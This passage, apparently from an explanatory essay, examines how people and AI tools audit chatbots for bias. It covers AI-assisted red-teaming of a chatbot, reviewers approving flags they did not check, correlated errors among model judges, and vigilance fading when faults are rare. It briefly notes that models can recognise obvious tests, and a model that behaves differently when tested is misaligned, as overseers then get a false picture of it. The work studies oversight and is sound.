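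The suggestions also influenced what students wrote themselves. In the AI condition, 19.1% of the suggested messages succeeded, compared with 12.9% of those that students wrote, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the tools, students succeeded with only 4.4% of their messages, so some may have learned from the examples. Six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one began writing prompts that "followed a similar style". If every auditor uses the same tool, their searches could become more alike over time, but the study was too short to test this.

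### Who judged success

The flagging tool reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted messages. Students entered the same category as the tool for 96% of these and the same severity for 81%. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unedited. One student said that when working with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

These figures, which suggest that students approved almost everything, are hard to reconcile with the success rate. Students judged only 51 assisted messages successful, so they must have concluded that the attack had not worked for at least 224 of the 275 flags. Park and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps students left the tool's category in the record even when they disagreed that there was a failure, in which case the 96% is weak evidence of real agreement. If the students' verdicts were right, the tool's precision was at most 19%.

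The study's main weakness is that the people who judged success had just seen the AI's assessment. The success rate may have risen from 4.0% to 14.2% because the suggested messages caused more failures, because the tool drew attention to failures that students had overlooked when working alone, or because the tool led them to count harmless replies as failures. Only the first two would be real improvements, and we can't tell from the success rate which occurred. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence that the tools changed how students audited, but weaker evidence that students found more real faults.

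The tools and the chatbot all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so the flagging tool may have shared some of the chatbot's blind spots.

Four people who evaluate AI systems for e-commerce then reviewed the students' findings. One said that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", rather than to attack systems themselves. They wanted to know how current the tools' strategies were, and to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix. To repeat a test this way, an organisation has to record the versions of both the auditing tools and the chatbot. Otherwise, a fall in failures could come from a change in the flagging tool.

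### What a reviewer adds to a tool

A reviewer who sees only the answers a tool flags can improve the results only by rejecting some of those flags. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are biased, and a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the biased answers and 95 of the other 950, and a person reads all 140. A compliant reviewer accepts every flag, while a careful one confirms 42 of the 45 biased answers and dismisses 85 of the 95 false alarms.

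| Who decides | Real faults reported | False alarms reported | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 45 | 95 | 90% | 32% |
| Tool and compliant reviewer | 45 | 95 | 90% | 32% |
| Tool and careful reviewer | 42 | 10 | 84% | 81% |

The compliant reviewer adds only a human signature, which may give the results more credibility than they deserve. The careful reviewer makes the report far more trustworthy but leaves out three real faults. Neither can catch the five biased answers the tool missed, because they are among the 860 that nobody read.

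To look for them, someone has to take a separate sample of the unflagged answers. If a reviewer reads 200 at random, the sample has about a one in four chance of containing none of the five. The reviewer would have to read nearly 390 for a 95% chance of including at least one. A random sample is therefore better for estimating how much a tool misses than for finding each fault.

A targeted sample can do better when the missed faults have something in common. If all five concern caste, and 60 of the unflagged answers contain Indian surnames, a reviewer who understands caste could find all five by reading those 60. But somebody first has to suspect that the tool handles caste poorly.

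*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for the main American food-assistance programme. Staff either review only the cases that AI flags or also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI caught every error it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target without ordinary reviews and 27 with them. When it caught only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The simulation concerns payment errors, not bias, but it shows how a separate check reduces dependence on the tool.

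### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI and combinations of the two on the same task. On average, combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a measure much like Cohen's d), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

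That meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap, so these figures don't show that combinations have become worse. Only 54 of the newer experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction for the newer meta-analysis.

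Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

These averages cover tasks very different from finding bias. They also compare each human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, but an auditor may not know which one that is. When nobody has a reliable list of the real faults, using both may be a sensible precaution even if one alone would have done slightly better.

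#### A small test on bias questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to bias detection. The researchers gave 416 people and two AI models 3,957 questions from eight collections, including one about bias. They based the bias questions on legal and medical sources. Answering them requires judging whether a difference between groups matters, as in the earlier tests that contrasted a baseball cap with a hijab.

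On the 58 bias questions reserved for the final test, the majority answer of three people was right 37.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right 72.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84.5%. When people could see Sonnet's top three answers, their accuracy rose to 69.0%, still below Sonnet's.

This is a poor result for human reviewers, but only 13 people answered the bias questions without help. The questions also test knowledge of law and medicine more than the ability to recognise an insult or an unfair assumption. Somebody who has faced discrimination might be much better than others at recognising these, even if they know no more about law or medicine.

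People were still right on four questions that Sonnet got wrong. They answered 22 of the 58 correctly, while Sonnet answered 49 correctly, including 31 that people got wrong. Always choosing the right source would have raised the score to 53, but it is hard to know which four answers to take from people. Across all eight collections, Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between human and AI answers, most of them based on how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

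Across all the collections, people who saw Sonnet's suggestions were also right less often on the questions it got wrong, at 20.6% compared with 36.7% for people without help. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. But the result resembles the shift towards biased advice among the recruiters and professionals.

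#### Where combining has worked

Fact-checking offers a more encouraging example. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and an AI checker could judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority judgment of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers gave people the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict.

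An audit could use the same design by showing recruiters comparable earlier applicants without a verdict on the new decision. However, Jain and colleagues found that evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice, so an organisation would need to keep checking that the comparisons still helped its recruiters.

The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. This could be a serious problem for bias detection, because a model may confidently label an insult it has never encountered as harmless, and the case would then never reach a person.

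### Do models make the same mistakes?

If human reviewers are scarce, an organisation could have a second model check the first, as long as the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how much more often two models gave the same answer than their accuracy alone would predict. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

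The study also found that model judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In an audit, a judge that associates career gaps with low commitment might fail to flag a résumé screener that does the same.

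Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 divided by 4.13, or about 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

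Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same tasks. That comparison favours people, because it uses ten human votes instead of nine and defines the right answer as the one most people chose. If models agree on an answer that differs from the majority's, the formula counts it as a shared error, even when there are good reasons for that answer.

Shi and colleagues found a similar difference with questions that had independent answers. People's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall but corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections, so a less accurate reviewer can be more useful as a second reader.

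A pair of models can miss fewer faults even when their mistakes are more alike. Suppose two older models each miss 20 of 50 biased answers, and 10 of those misses are the same. Two newer models each miss only five, and four are the same. The newer pair shares a larger proportion of its mistakes, but only four biased answers get past both models, compared with 10 for the older pair. The second model helps less in the newer pair, though, catching only one of the first model's five misses, compared with 10 of 20 in the older pair. Agreement between the newer models is also weaker evidence that an answer is harmless than it would be if their errors were independent.

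Goel and colleagues used models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither they nor Kohli tested bias detection. The hate-speech judges all went wrong on the same statements, which suggests that the problem of shared errors extends to bias, but nobody seems to have measured whether it grows from one generation of bias detectors to the next.

### What researchers have not compared

No published study appears to have given the same bias-detection task to people and to several generations of models, which could show whether people are losing their advantage. Research on successive models has instead measured how biased the models are. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined the characters that five OpenAI models invented. The link between a character's traits and features such as ethnicity mostly weakened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often strengthened again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Newer models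 are therefore not always less biased, but this finding is not direct evidence of how well they detect bias in other systems.

Comparing separate studies can't show how people's performance relative to AI is changing as systems improve. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of Xu and colleagues' questions, while the equivalent figure for Sonnet 4.6 in Shi and colleagues' study was 12.7%. These figures aren't comparable because the questions were different, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models still made mistakes, after rejecting several that models had nearly mastered.

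The direct comparisons in bias work also use models that are no longer the strongest. The crowdworkers who listed possible harms were compared with GPT-3, the study of whether models can represent identity groups used GPT-4, and Park and colleagues' tools ran on Gemini 2.5. No one seems to have repeated these comparisons with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which extracted the data for the 2026 meta-analysis. It also appears that no one has asked members of an affected group and a current auditing agent to search the same chatbot for the same length of time, with independent judges assessing what each found.

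A useful study would count the real faults that only people found, since an organisation would miss these if it stopped using people to look for them. Each repeat of the study would need new faults, because a published set can end up in the next model's training data. If the share of faults found only by people kept falling towards zero, the case for using people as detectors would weaken, however well they performed alone.

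### Why people may lose ground

Software can already check far more answers than people can. A person who reads one answer a minute needs almost 17 hours to read 1,000, and a popular chatbot can produce that many in moments. People can therefore read only a sample of its conversations, while a model can read all of them. A model can also apply one definition of bias to every answer, whereas human raters disagree with each other and get tired. But when the model is wrong, the same consistency may lead it to overlook every insult of a particular kind.

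Better systems could make human review harder. If the chatbot in the earlier example improves so that only five of its 1,000 answers are biased, the same tool will flag four or five of those and about 100 unbiased ones. The reviewer would then dismiss more than 20 flags for every correct one, and might reasonably start to expect the next flag to be wrong too.

People are bad at watching for rare signals over long periods. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research showing that observers were less likely to detect a signal as signals became rarer and the watch became longer. Training doesn't remove the problem, which a study cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in newly trained airport security screeners.

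*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people supervising an AI agent often missed defects with no visible symptoms and remained confident in the result. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when they came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that seeing an obvious failure makes people more careful only briefly.

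An organisation could mix known biased answers into the work that human reviewers check, which would make faults less rare and show how many the reviewers catch. But if a model catches more of the planted faults at a lower cost, the results will strengthen the case for replacing the reviewers.

### What people may still add

The best-supported reason to keep people involved is that they make different mistakes from models. In all eight of Shi and colleagues' collections, people correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong. People can add this benefit even if they are no more accurate than AI, but only if they work independently, because a reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may repeat its mistakes.

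People also know things that nobody has written down. The South Korean tutor's search, for example, drew on what he had heard about local parents' preferences, and a model can't learn from conversations that leave no record. Once the tutor reports the problem, though, developers can add it to their tests, and software can look for it everywhere. People's advantage here is noticing a harm first, and it lasts only while new harms keep appearing or old ones remain unrecorded.

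That is a stronger argument than the claim that models lack social understanding, since some models already predict what the average American finds appropriate better than nearly any individual does. But an average can hide what a small group experiences, and the available evidence suggests that models represent those experiences less well.

Detecting harm also requires knowledge of how an institution works. An employee may know that recruiters never open applications below a certain score, or that a complaints inbox has had no owner since a reorganisation. Either fact could make a small statistical gap seriously harmful, and neither appears in a model's output. But learning such facts depends partly on access. An auditing agent that can read a company's messages and interview its staff might learn more than an outside human auditor who sees only the official documents, though staff might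 tell a trusted colleague things they would not type into a company system.

People may also be useful because they use products for ordinary purposes, such as returning a pair of shoes, so their requests do not look like tests. Models can often recognise an obvious test, and automated tests that look artificial might therefore give a false picture of how a system behaves.

### Who decides what counts as harm

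These arguments all concern accuracy, but people may also have a claim to decide what counts as harm. If a model could predict with 95% accuracy which answers a group of blind applicants would call demeaning, an employer could find most of those answers without asking anyone. That accuracy wouldn't by itself justify letting the employer set the standard alone, or giving the applicants no way to change it.

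One reason is that "demeaning" is partly a standard that people set. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions needs human grounding, especially in unfamiliar situations where AI can't reliably tell what people want. Another reason is fairness. Applicants bear the consequences of a lax standard, while the employer pays for a stricter one. This gives the employer an incentive to prefer a lax standard, which a more accurate model does not remove.

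The claim has limits. Members of a group disagree, and whoever speaks for them may not represent them well. Carers' views, for example, differ from those of autistic people. A decision can also affect several groups, as when more urgent care for some patients takes resources from others, so no single group can reasonably settle it. Other questions are factual, such as whether a selection rate is 45% or 60%, and a group's preferences can't settle them.

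People affected by an AI system can decide what counts as harm without doing all the detecting themselves. The graduates in South Korea considered it harmful when a chatbot told them to overcome discrimination by their own efforts. A developer could adopt that judgement and have a model search thousands of conversations for similar advice. The graduates would still need to review a sample of the results, including conversations the model had cleared, to check that it was applying the standard as they meant it.

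Consultation alone gives people little authority. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop its welfare experiment, but the city continued until its own measurements showed poor results. If affected people are to decide what counts as harm, an organisation has to say in advance which decisions are theirs and what it must do when they object. Better detection can inform those decisions without settling who has the right to make them.
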